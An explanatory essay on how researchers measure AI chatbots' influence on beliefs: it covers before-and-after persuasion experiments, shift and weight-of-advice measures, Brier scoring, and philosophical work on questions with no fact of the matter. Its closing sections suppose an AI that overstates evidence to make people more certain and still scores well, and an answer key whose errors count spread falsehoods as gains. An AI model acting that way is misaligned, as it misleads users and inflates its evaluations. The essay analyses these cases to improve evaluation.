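# Measuring whether AI improves people's beliefs when a question may have no true answer

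## What is measured when an AI changes a belief

People sometimes change their beliefs after talking with chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists now run large experiments on this influence. Some study it as a danger, because a persuasive machine could spread falsehoods or propaganda, and others as a possible remedy for false beliefs. Both groups have to judge whether a change was an improvement, and they usually do this by checking whether the person's belief moved closer to the truth. This test works well enough for questions like which city hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics. It is much less clear how to apply it to whether a strike failed, what a poem means or how a court should read a statute, because informed people disagree about such questions and there may be no correct answer. Much of the difficulty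 already arises in what the experimenters record.

### The before-and-after design

In the standard experiment, a person rates their confidence in a statement, talks with an AI, and rates it again. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) applied this design to conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they found credible and gave their reasons. A language model condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Such a rating is a credence, a degree of belief in a statement. Philosophers usually write credences on a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 80 is a credence of 0.80.

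The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a group. In the second of the paper's two experiments, 336 people had a conversation in which the AI disputed their theory with reasons and evidence, 364 read a single tailored message, and a control group of 203 talked with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs as companions. Among the 336, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9, a drop of 14.6 points. In the control group, it fell by 1.4 points.

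The control group talked about cats and dogs because ratings can fall without any argument. Costello and colleagues kept only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher. Every rating contains some noise, from passing moods or imprecise use of the slider, and a group selected for high ratings will include more people whose ratings were pushed up by noise than down. Their average therefore tends to fall on a second rating, which is called regression to the mean. Subtracting the control group's change removes this effect and leaves a drop of about 13 points due to the argument.

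Another reason to have the control group talk to a chatbot instead of simply waiting is that, when some of the questions are about chatbots, a few minutes with one on any subject might teach someone something relevant. *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on support for policy proposals, had its control participants chat with an AI about travel. Half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots.

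Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, comparing their final ratings is enough to estimate the effect of the conversation, even without a first rating. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covers nearly 77,000 UK adults and 707 political issues, defines the effect as the treatment group's average opinion afterwards minus the control group's. The first rating adds a record of how much each person moved. That record is noisier than it looks, because the control group corrects only the average, and nobody can observe how the same person would have answered after the other conversation.

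Even a careful study has some weaknesses. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1% of those whose theory the AI disputed left before the second rating, against 2.4% of the control group. If the leavers were mostly annoyed and unmoved, the average among those who stayed would overstate the AI's effect, but counting every leaver as unchanged still left an effect of 12.5 points. The timing of the first rating might also matter, since explaining a belief at length can weaken or harden it. In their other experiment, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 10.3 points when the first rating came before the explanation and 10.9 when it came after. This is evidence against a large artefact but not a small one, because the comparison had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least six or seven points. The second rating also normally comes only minutes after the first.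 When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

### Movement, movement toward the AI, and accuracy

If a study shows that the AI changed people's ratings, we can ask separately how far their beliefs moved, whether they moved toward the AI's position, and whether they became more correct. Only the question about correctness needs a ground truth, meaning the correct answer.

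In Seattle, 65,000 workers went on strike from 6 to 11 February 1919. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first general strike in the United States. A hypothetical reader has a credence of 0.40 in the statement "The Seattle General Strike of 1919 was a failure". She asks an AI, which states a credence of 0.90 and gives its reasons. Afterwards her credence is 0.70.

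Her belief shift is the rating after minus the rating before, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. She has also made a belief switch, since she began on the "false" side of the midpoint and finished on the "true" side. Because the AI gave a number, one can also work out what share of the gap between them she closed. Researchers on advice-taking call this the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (after − before) / (advice − before) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.6

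A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means she averaged it with her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

An evaluator with all of this information still cannot tell whether the reader is better off, because that depends on whether the statement is true. If it is true, its truth value is 1 and her distance from that value has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.30. If it is false, its truth value is 0 and her distance has grown from 0.40 to 0.70. (The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares these distances.) If the statement is neither true nor false, there is no distance to compute.

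The weight of advice is more useful than a check of how close people end up to the AI, because someone may finish close either by moving a long way or by starting nearby. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that the weight of advice is high for the person who moved and low for the one who was already there. But *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can be negative or exceed 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had told the Seattle reader 0.41 and she had moved from 0.40 to 0.45, her weight of advice would be 5, which makes no sense as a measure of deference. Averages also depend on who is included. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who revised their choice and 0.41 when the 77 who changed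 nothing were counted as zeros.

More basically, the formula requires a number from the adviser, and in most persuasive conversations the AI argues for a side without stating a credence. One could treat the case against a conspiracy theory as advice of 0, in which case the participants in Costello and colleagues' study moved about 18% of the way to 0 on average (14.6 points out of 80.5). But the 0 would be the analyst's assumption, and assuming a different number would give a different weight.

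### Shift and switch in an experiment

Shift and switch are the natural measures when the AI takes a side without giving a number. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used both in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, which reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers filed the plan in advance) with 304 adults in the United States. Each participant rated twelve factual claims and twelve opinions, before and after reading a ready-made AI answer about each one, and had no conversation with the AI. The answers varied in detail and tone. Some hedged, some were neutral, and some used words such as "undoubtedly".

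The slider ran from 0 to 100, and participants could not leave it at 50. Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each rating, so that the sign gives the person's side and the size gives the strength of the belief. Writing *x*ᵢ for the initial rating on this new scale and *x*ₚ for the rating after the AI's answer, a belief switch occurs when *x*ₚ · *x*ᵢ is less than 0. For belief shift they use a variant of the simple difference,

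belief shift toward the AI = *a* · (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵢ),

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. A positive value therefore always means movement toward the AI, whichever side the AI took.

Shift and switch can give different results. After a supportive answer, a person who goes from 20 to 45 on the original slider has shifted by 25 points without switching, while a person who goes from 45 to 55 has switched with a shift of only 10. The two measures also differed for tone. Neutral and emphatic answers both produced larger average shifts toward the AI than hedged ones (15.6 and 13.2 points, against 10.6), but only neutral answers clearly produced more switches. A researcher who counted only switches might have concluded that emphatic language made no difference.

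Wu and colleagues also sorted all the responses by type. In 21.0% of them, the person switched to the AI's side. In 28.7%, the person became surer of a view the AI shared, and in 9.0%, less sure of a view it opposed. The person did not move in 22.1% and moved away from the AI in 19.3%. Some participants had misread which side the AI was on, and when Wu and colleagues re-sorted the responses by the side participants thought the AI had taken, movement away dropped to 12.2%.

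The average shift toward the AI was 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions. The share of ratings on the AI's side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% for factual claims and from 50.0% to 65.2% for opinions. These shares were calculated the same way and rose by similar amounts, but only the rise for factual claims is a gain in accuracy, because Wu and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right about every factual claim, without telling the participants. If the AI had been wrong every time and people had moved just as far, the average shift would still have been 15.4 points, but accuracy would have fallen. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI argued each side half the time, and nobody had marked either side as correct.

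No group rated the statements twice without seeing an AI answer, so some of the 15.4-point change could have come from rating them a second time. This does not affect the comparisons between tones, because every participant saw every tone, and tones and statements were paired at random. The gap between facts and opinions is harder to interpret because participants could earn a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, which gave them a reason to follow a knowledgeable-sounding source on those claims but not on the opinions.

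### Credences and attitudes

The slider in that experiment measured two different things. For factual claims, its ends meant "certainly false" and "certainly true", so the rating was a credence. For opinions, they meant "completely disagree" and "completely agree", so the rating was an attitude, a stance for or against something. Either kind of rating can be subtracted to get a change, so it is easy to forget that one result is a change in credence and the other a change in attitude.

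A credence of 0.50 expresses uncertainty, but a rating in the middle of an attitude scale may be a settled opinion, which is why some researchers ask about certainty separately. Participants in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) rated whether feminism has "not gone far enough" (0) or has "gone too far" (10), and after the conversation they also said how certain they were. Someone can answer 5 and be entirely certain. Her error can't be measured as it can for a credence, because neither end of the attitude scale is the true answer. Facts can still change attitudes. For example, a person may drop her support for a policy on learning that it has failed wherever governments have tried it. But if anything improved, it was her belief about the policy's record, which the attitude scale doesn't measure.

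Shu and colleagues measured attitudes in an experiment in which 1,912 people read summaries of the Seattle strike and of student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or by GPT-4o. They did not measure opinions beforehand, so the result rests on random assignment alone. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, averaged 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's. The difference is small, but it arose even though the AI summaries were factually accurate. Shu and colleagues did not ask how confident readers were that the strike had failed, so the result does not show whether that belief changed.

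Asking for a credence does not settle whether there is a true answer. People can put a number on nearly any sentence if one end of the slider is labelled "certainly true". They can easily give a credence for the Seattle statement, though it combines matters of record with a judgement about what counts as failure.

### Ground truth and the answer key

When evaluators score accuracy, they use an answer key, the list of answers they have recorded as correct, because they never have direct access to the truth. For factual claims, the key and the truth mostly match. Wu and colleagues took their answer key from FAViQ, a dataset of claims derived from questions that people had asked search engines, and checked by hand that the claims they used were current and unambiguous. The check matters because errors in the key are not visible in the results. If the key is wrong about a claim, a participant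 who moves toward the truth is scored as having got worse.

A study can also rely on an answer key that nobody has written out. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants chose the conspiracy theories, and the researchers measured the fall in belief. By calling that fall "debunking", the researchers treat each theory as false. This is surely right for most popular conspiracy theories, but they grant that some conspiracies are real. If the AI talked someone out of believing in a real one, that would appear in the data as a success.

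An evaluator could mark the Seattle statement "true" or "false" in the answer key and still compute a score. The reader's 0.30 shift would count as progress under one answer and as damage under the other. The before-and-after design cannot justify either answer, so the evaluator would need some other reason to call the shift an improvement.

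## What it means for a question to have no fact of the matter

An evaluator may be unable to mark "The Seattle General Strike of 1919 was a failure" as true or false for different reasons. The evidence could be missing, the word "failure" could be too loose, or there may be nothing about the strike, or about what the word means, that makes either answer correct. In the last case, philosophers say that there is no fact of the matter. In everyday speech, people use the phrase for almost any question they cannot settle, but an evaluator has to be stricter, because more evidence or better wording will produce a correct answer in some of these cases and not in others.

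### Four reasons why an answer may be missing

A question can have an answer that nobody knows, as Dworkin (1978) shows in *No Right Answer?* with the example of Richard III. Historians are unsure whether he murdered the two princes who disappeared from the Tower of London in 1483, but he either murdered them or did not.

A question can also be underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the answer depends on. "Which country did best at the 2008 Summer Olympics?" has no single answer, because China won the most gold medals and the United States won the most medals overall. Once the questioner says which count matters, anyone can look the answer up.

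Other questions contain a vague term, such as "middle-aged". A man of fifty is middle-aged and a boy of twelve is not, but no single day between those ages seems to make the difference, even though enough days together do. *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy* reserves the word "vague" for this phenomenon, which is behind the sorites paradox. Vagueness causes trouble only in borderline cases, so we can classify the man of fifty without a sharper definition.

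Finally, a question can ask about a fictional detail, such as Hamlet's blood group. Nothing in the play makes one answer correct. Blood groups are not vague in the way that middle age is, the question is fully specified, and there is no test result to find. McGinn's *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* gives fictional characters as one model of what philosophers might mean by indeterminacy, the usual technical term for having no fact of the matter.

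These conditions can overlap, and philosophers disagree about where borderline cases belong. Some hold that middle age has a sharp boundary we cannot discover, so a borderline case has an answer that we don't know. Others hold that nothing settles whether a borderline case counts as middle age. The Seattle statement is at least underspecified. The strikers went back to work without winning the higher pay they had sought for shipyard workers, but during the strike they organised kitchens and kept essential services running. A historian could call the strike a failure as a wage dispute and a success as a demonstration of what workers could organise. Better wording would not settle whether it was a failure all things considered, because that disagreement is about how much each result should count.

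### The logic of indeterminacy

The claim that a question has no answer is surprisingly hard to state without contradiction. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003), a philosophy dissertation, illustrates this with Jud, a man on the border of baldness. Suppose that neither "Jud is bald" nor "Jud is not bald" is true. A statement is true exactly when things are as it describes them. Since "Jud is bald" is not true, Jud is not bald. But since "Jud is not bald" is not true either, it is not the case that Jud is not bald. These conclusions contradict each other.

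The philosopher Hartry Field argues in *No fact of the matter* (2003) that we can escape such difficulties only by rejecting the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation holds. Rejecting the law is different from denying it. Asserting that Jud is neither bald nor not bald leads back to the contradiction. Field doesn't accept that Jud is either bald or not bald, but he doesn't accept the negation of that claim either. This differs from ordinary ignorance, because someone who merely doesn't know whether Richard killed the princes still accepts that he either did or did not.

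According to Dietz's *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Field sees no reasonable prospect of stating the conditions under which something is indefinite. He instead tries to say what it is to believe that something is indefinite, which also affects how much credence a person should give to each answer. Dietz doubts that this account can meet all the objections to it.

Field's examples also show where a missing fact might come from. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* considers speakers who used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. An object on the moon can have more mass than an object on earth and still weigh less. Nothing in how these speakers used the phrase favours mass over weight, so there is no determinate fact about whether the object on the moon is heavier in their sense. If one object has both more mass and more weight than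 another, it is heavier in their sense. The word "failure" may work similarly. A strike that wins nothing, breaks the union and discourages other workers has failed in any ordinary sense, but when a strike's results are mixed, the way people use the word may not settle whether it failed.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Another approach is to ask whether one person in a disagreement must be mistaken. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity believes the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them enough. Most people would say that neither has to correct her belief.

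Kölbel then gives a short proof that this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made one, even if nobody can find out which. The same reasoning applies to any disagreement.

Realists accept the proof and conclude that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong. Others respond that the two women do not really disagree, because each is only reporting her own preference. Kölbel objects that we distinguish preferences from judgements of quality. Someone who believed on Monday that Matisse was better can look at more paintings and decide on Wednesday that this belief was false, without denying that she preferred Matisse on Monday.

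Kölbel proposes changing the rule about mistakes, so that a belief is mistaken if it is not true in the believer's own perspective. A perspective assigns truth values to propositions, and different people may have different perspectives. He grants that treating disagreement as a sign of error is usually valuable, since it gives people a reason to argue and share what they know. But a belief that sardines are tasty has to fit the believer's own appetite, and appetites differ, so it would make no sense to require everyone to agree. People can still be wrong about such things in their own perspective, for example because they have forgotten what sardines taste like.

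If Kölbel is right, an evaluator could in principle score each person by her own perspective, but a conversation with an AI might change that perspective along with the belief. Suppose an AI persuades Felicity that Matisse is better. Her new belief is a mistake if her standards have stayed the same, but may be correct if they have changed. Ratings taken before and after the conversation do not distinguish these cases.

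John MacFarlane's relativism, which he developed most fully in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), makes truth depend on the standards of whoever is assessing a claim. An adult who no longer likes a dish she liked as a child should therefore judge her childhood claim "This is delicious" to be false and take it back, although she did nothing wrong in making it. In an experiment, the answer key would then depend on the evaluator's taste, and a second evaluator with different tastes could be equally entitled to the opposite key.

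Crispin Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) introduced the term "cognitive command". A subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a shortcoming in how someone formed their view, such as poor evidence or bad reasoning, unless vagueness or something similar excuses the disagreement. Arithmetic has cognitive command. In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021), Wright describes two diners who agree to leave a 12 percent tip and then disagree about what that comes to. At least one of them has miscalculated, pressed a wrong key or used a faulty phone. Questions about what is funny probably lack cognitive command.

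The lack of cognitive command does not show that a question has no true answer. According to Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Wright once defended the view that two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either reasoning badly, even though only one of them is right. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it means that someone can reach a false belief by a flawless method. Wright eventually gave up the view for relativism, and Davis thinks he did so too soon. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* similarly argues that moral realists can accept disagreements in which nobody reasons badly. If these papers are right, a question may have a correct answer that evaluators could never defend by pointing to an error in the other side's evidence or reasoning.

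### Concepts that people never stop disputing

Most interpretive questions differ from questions of taste. People who argue about whether a country is democratic give each other evidence and expect it to count, which they seldom do when they disagree about whether sardines taste good. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tries to explain how such a dispute can be rational even though no argument will end it.

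Gallie imagines teams playing a bowling game that has no points and no referee. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does. One team has perfected speed and another direction. All the teams admire and try to carry on the same original way of playing, which combined speed, direction, height and spin but did not fix how much each should count.

Gallie thinks "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in roughly this way. People use each term to praise a complex achievement whose parts they can rank differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. They know that others use the term differently, and they defend their own use. Some people consider the majority's power to choose and remove governments the most important part of democracy. Others stress the equal chance of all citizens to reach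 positions of leadership, or continuous participation in political life.

Gallie adds two conditions to answer the objection that the parties are simply using one word for several things. First, the rival uses must derive from an exemplar that everyone accepts, such as the tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality in the case of democracy. Second, it must be plausible that competition between the uses helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement. The second condition is demanding, and Gallie admits that competition over the word "democracy" may only inflame political conflict.

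In Gallie's account, people can change their minds for good reasons. A wavering supporter of one team may see a rival play so well that she recognises more clearly something she had always valued in the game. She changes sides, while firmer supporters who notice the same performance are only a little shaken. Her change is reasonable given what she already believed, although the performance would not have won over everyone. Gallie therefore rejects the idea that an argument is rational only if it could eventually persuade everyone.

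He argues that no general principle could decide which use of a contested concept is best. But someone could accept that and still believe that one use is best, so he does not quite show that these questions have no correct answers.

### One correct reading or several

Literary critics disagree about what an interpretation has to get right. The critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that a text means what its author intended to convey. He thought that this meaning stays fixed while its significance, which is its relation to some reader, period or idea, changes over time.

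One of Hirsch's examples is Wordsworth's short poem "A slumber did my spirit seal", which ends with a dead woman turning with the earth among rocks, stones and trees. Cleanth Brooks read these lines as expressing the speaker's horror at her lifelessness, while F. W. Bateson read them as consoling, because she had joined the life of nature. Hirsch judged Bateson's reading more probable, arguing that Wordsworth thought of nature as alive at that time. This argument rests on evidence, so a newly discovered letter could strengthen or overturn it. On Hirsch's view, the question about the poem resembles the one about Richard III.

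Joseph Margolis, a philosopher of art, denied that interpretations generally have to be true or false. He proposed that critics judge them by weaker values, such as "plausible". Two readings that could not both be true can both be plausible. In *Rightness and Reasons* (1993), Michael Krausz used the name "singularists" for people who believe that every work has exactly one ideally admissible interpretation, and "multiplists" for people who believe that some works have more than one. Multiplists can still reject some readings. Krausz also allows that a critic may have good reasons to prefer one admissible reading, even if those reasons don't rule out the others.

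Robert Stecker has argued that much of this dispute disappears once critics state their aims. One critic may want to know what Wordsworth meant, while another looks for the reading that makes the poem most rewarding today. The first aim can support a single correct account, even a complicated one that includes deliberate ambiguity, while the second can support many acceptable readings that do not combine into one. If critics with different aims disagree, their question was underspecified, like the one about the Olympic medals.

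Stecker's distinction does not settle disagreements between critics who share an aim, since two people may both want the most rewarding reading but value different things in poetry. An author's intention may also be incomplete. If Wordsworth never decided between horror and consolation, Hirsch's standard would not determine which reading is correct, though it could still rule out a reading that Wordsworth certainly did not intend.

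In law too, a judge may have to decide a case that the lawmakers' intentions do not settle. Dworkin imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. Very few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts when they voted, and they are now evenly divided on the question. A judge who wanted only to recover their intention might find none. A judge who asks what the words ordinarily mean, or which reading best fits the rest of the law, may still find an answer. Which of these aims a judge ought to have is itself a disputed legal question, so specifying the aim does not end the dispute in law the way it can in criticism.

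Historians also ask different kinds of questions about the same event. They may be able to learn from letters and union minutes what the Seattle strikers hoped to achieve. They may also ask whether the strike made later strikes less likely, a causal question that may have an answer nobody can establish. How important the strike was in American history depends partly on what the historian considers important. Someone who calls the strike a failure could be expressing a view on any of these questions.

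### Dworkin's case for right answers

Dworkin thought that people conclude far too easily that an interpretive or moral question has no right answer. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) considers someone who cannot decide whether abortion is wicked, because the arguments against it seem stronger to her in some moods but not in others. This is enough to justify saying that she is uncertain, but not that there is no right answer. She can be uncertain even if abortion is in fact wicked or in fact not wicked, whereas calling the question indeterminate denies that it is either. The claim of indeterminacy therefore competes with the claims that abortion is wicked and that it is not, and it needs as much support as they do. An observer who notices that other people disagree also needs a further argument to conclude that the question has no right answer.

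Being unsure of the answer to a question and believing it has no answer can lead people to act differently. Dworkin points out that the Catholic Church asks even those who are unsure whether a fetus is a person to oppose abortion, because it would be terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. That argument has some force for a person who is uncertain, but none for a person who is convinced that the question has no answer, because on that view the fetus could not turn out either to be a person or not to be one.

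Dworkin accepts some claims of indeterminacy. He believes that Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but he denies that Picasso and Beethoven were exactly equal or that either was greater than the other. His reason is that artists respond to particular traditions, so only rough comparisons make sense across very different ones. This is a view about art, and others may reject it. Dworkin insists that the reason for a claim of indeterminacy must always come from within the subject. Showing that a moral question has no answer requires a moral reason, and in law it requires a legal one.

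Some legal theories give a reason to think that some cases have no answer. Simple forms of legal positivism hold that only past official decisions supply legal reasons, and sometimes no past decision favours either side. Lawyers who reject such theories cannot infer that a case has no answer merely because good lawyers disagree about it. In a 1978 paper, Dworkin adds that lawyers treat every contract as either valid, in which case judges must enforce it, or not valid, in which case they must refuse. A legal system could create a third category, the "inchoate" contract, which judges may enforce or not as they think best. But anyone who claims that our law already contains this category has to show that it does, and lawyers do not talk as if it did.

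### Replies to Dworkin

In *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, Tormin objects that Dworkin asks more of people who claim indeterminacy than of everyone else. Dworkin would let someone who studies the arguments and finds those against abortion convincing conclude that it is wrong, but would let someone who studies them equally carefully, and can explain why neither side succeeds, conclude only that she is uncertain. Tormin cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a proper search that finds no conclusive reason for any option can sometimes justify the belief that the reasons cannot be ranked.

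Raz's point has some force. Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if the search would probably have found it. The evidence is strong when someone has searched a small room for a piano and much weaker when philosophers have searched for the answer to a hard moral question. People can therefore sometimes conclude from a failed search that a question is indeterminate, but this does not make indeterminacy the default.

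Tormin also defends indeterminacy by appealing to epistemic modesty, the recognition that human reason has limits, but this seems to support Dworkin's view more. If our reasoning is limited, we may miss an answer that exists, so a modest person should say that she is uncertain. Tormin even grants that there would be no indeterminacy if we were omniscient. But if an omniscient being would know the answer, then there is an answer and we just don't know it.

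One can also answer Dworkin by supplying the argument he asks for. Kölbel gives a reason why beliefs about tasty food need not agree, and the case of "heavier than" provides a reason based on how people used the phrase. Dworkin might object that this second reason comes from outside the subject, since he says that whether wine can be noble is a question about aesthetics, not meaning. That objection is plausible for nobility but less plausible for "heavier than", because physicists already know the mass and weight of both objects and the only remaining question is what the speakers meant.

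Someone can therefore argue for indeterminacy, but only one question at a time. It would be impractical for a research team to write a philosophical argument for each of the 707 issues in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### An answer key that evaluators can defend

Evaluators can tell that they cannot score a question without knowing whether it has a true answer. A truth score requires an answer key, and the key should be publicly defensible, meaning that evaluators can justify it to informed people who disagree about the answer, with reasons those people can recognise as good. Evaluators can justify the answer to the restaurant tip question by showing the calculation. They have no comparable justification for an answer about Richard III's guilt, although he was either guilty or not, and they will never have one for Hamlet's blood group. If Wright's earlier position is correct, some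 questions have true answers that flawless reasoners still dispute, and evaluators could not defend a key for those questions either.

Evaluators' options still depend on why a question is hard to score. If the answer is unknown, they can keep the ratings and score them if the evidence turns up. If the question is underspecified, they can reword it. If it uses a vague term, they can score the clear cases and leave out the borderline ones. None of these methods helps when nothing makes any one answer correct.

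Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013) makes a similar point against Dworkin's theory of law. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, doesn't need to persuade other judges or citizens, because a right answer is right however few people believe it. The post grants that this may be correct in theory but considers it largely beside the point. An evaluator faces a similar problem, because a score is of little use as public evidence if it convinces only people who already accept the answer key.

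This weaker standard does avoid Dworkin's objection in its original form. Saying "we cannot defend a key" does not imply that there is no truth, just as saying "I am uncertain" does not, and Dworkin lets people say the latter without further argument. The evaluators may even be privately convinced that the strike failed and still see that they could not justify that answer to a well-informed historian who disagrees.

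However, the standard requires evaluators to judge who is informed. If anyone's dissent could disqualify an answer key, evaluators could not score beliefs about the shape of the earth. Tormin's definition of reasonable disagreement may help. It applies when a large enough group of intelligent and competent people have examined a moral claim for long enough, under favourable conditions, without reaching significant agreement. But someone still has to decide who is competent. Evaluators can point to specific evidence that dissenters about the shape of the earth have ignored or misread. In the abortion debate, though, one side may consider the other's moral judgement incompetent precisely because of its view on abortion, and an evaluator who agreed would be assuming the answer.

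Withholding a truth score can also hide an improvement in people's beliefs. In 1850, educated Americans disagreed about whether slavery was wrong. An evaluator who looked for an answer key that both sides could accept would have found none, and would have given no truth score to a pamphlet that turned readers against slavery or to one that persuaded them to support it. The first pamphlet would still have improved its readers' beliefs. Dworkin says that being unable to convince an opponent counts against a view without refuting it, and the example supports him. Evaluators must never report a missing score as a finding that nobody's beliefs improved.

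Dworkin also anticipates the reply that an evaluator without an answer can abstain. Suppose Congress orders a statue of whichever was the greater artist, Picasso or Beethoven. If the question has no aesthetic answer, the agency in charge still has to decide what to do, and it would have to defend building nothing as it would any other choice. Evaluators likewise need a reason to withhold a truth score.

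The purpose of the score can give evaluators a reason not to use one side's answer as the key. The score's readers include people on both sides of the question, and they want to know whether an AI made beliefs more accurate. If the key adopts one side's answer, readers on the other side learn only that people moved toward that answer, which they already knew from the belief shift. An evaluator with a different purpose might reasonably choose differently. For example, a church could test a chatbot against its own doctrine, as long as it reported the result as agreement with doctrine. Under the weaker standard, evaluators no longer have to prove that a question has no answer, but they still have to meet a form of Dworkin's objection by defending their choice of whose disagreement counts and what the score is for.

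## How movement toward the truth is scored, and where the score fails

Even with a defensible answer key, evaluators need a rule that turns a person's credences before and after a conversation into a gain or loss in accuracy. Two obvious candidates are the signed shift in credence toward the true answer and the fall in the Brier score. They can rank two AIs differently, and neither can be used unmodified when the question has no true answer.

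### Two ways to score a change

The signed shift is the belief shift, counted as positive if the person moved toward the keyed answer and negative if she moved away from it:

signed shift = *k* · (after − before),

where *k* is 1 if the key marks the statement true and −1 if the key marks it false. The formula that Wu and colleagues used for movement toward the AI has the same form, but its sign depends on which side the AI took.

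The Brier score is (credence − truth value)². Someone who is certain of the right answer scores 0, and someone who is certain of the wrong one scores 1. The evaluator calculates the score before and after the conversation, and counts a lower score afterward as a gain in accuracy.

If "The Seattle General Strike of 1919 was a failure" is true, the reader who went from 0.40 to 0.70 on it has a signed shift of +0.30, and her Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. If it is false, her signed shift is −0.30 and her Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.49. Under either score, whether the conversation counts as a gain or a harm depends only on the answer key.

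Her Brier score rises by 0.33 if the statement is false but falls by only 0.27 if it is true, because squaring makes large errors count for more. On average, her move improves her score only if the statement is more than 55% likely to be true. This threshold is always halfway between her old and new credences.

### Why the signed shift favours overconfidence

The two scores always agree on whether a person moved closer to the keyed answer on a single statement, but they can disagree when an evaluator averages over many statements.

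Suppose the available evidence supports a credence of 0.70 in each of ten statements, and seven of them turn out to be true. People start with a credence of 0.50 in all ten. One AI describes the evidence fairly and brings them to 0.70. Another overstates it and brings them to 1. With the fair AI, people move 0.20 toward the truth on seven statements and 0.20 away from it on three, for an average signed shift of 0.08. With the overstating AI, the average shift is 0.20, so it looks more than twice as good. Brier scores, where lower is better, give the opposite result. The average score starts at 0.25, falls to 0.21 with the fair AI, and rises to 0.30 with the overstating AI because people are certain of three false statements.

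The Brier score gives the better result here because it is strictly proper. This means that a person expects her best score if she reports her actual credence, and expects a worse one if she reports anything else. To see why, let *p* be her credence and *r* the number she reports. She expects to score (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

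Her report affects only the term (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* = *p*. In *Scoring rules*, the philosopher John Norton says such rules are commonly used to get people to reveal probabilities they might otherwise keep to themselves. The algebra works equally well for judging an AI, with *p* as the degree of support from the evidence and *r* as the credence people end up with.

The expected signed shift is (2*p* − 1)(after − before). Whenever *p* is above 0.50, this grows as the final credence rises to 1, however weak the evidence. A company that used signed shift to choose between versions of a chatbot would therefore tend to pick the version that left people most certain, as long as that version was right more often than wrong. The signed shift is still useful for describing how far people moved, since it is in the same units as the slider.

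### What errors in the key do

An evaluator can use a good scoring rule and still get the wrong result if the answer key contains errors. How much those errors distort the result depends on whether the AI makes the same ones.

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of a set of statements and moves people 0.30 toward its answer on every one. People gain 0.30 on the 90% it gets right and lose 0.30 on the other 10%, so the true average gain is 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.24.

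Now suppose that the key is also wrong about 10% of the statements, and that its errors are independent of the AI's. The key and the AI agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The evaluator therefore sees movement toward the key on 82% of the statements and away from it on 18%, and reports a gain of (0.82 − 0.18) × 0.30 = 0.192. This is too low, but someone who knows the key's error rate can correct it. Independent errors of 10% multiply the signed shift by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, so the true gain is 0.192 / 0.8 = 0.24.

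If the key instead has exactly the same errors as the AI, people always appear to move toward the right answer, and the evaluator reports a gain of 0.30. Each false belief the AI spread counts as an improvement. The evaluator could also wrongly rank a more accurate AI below this one. An AI that was right about everything, and moved people just as far, would disagree with this key on 10% of the statements and score only 0.24.

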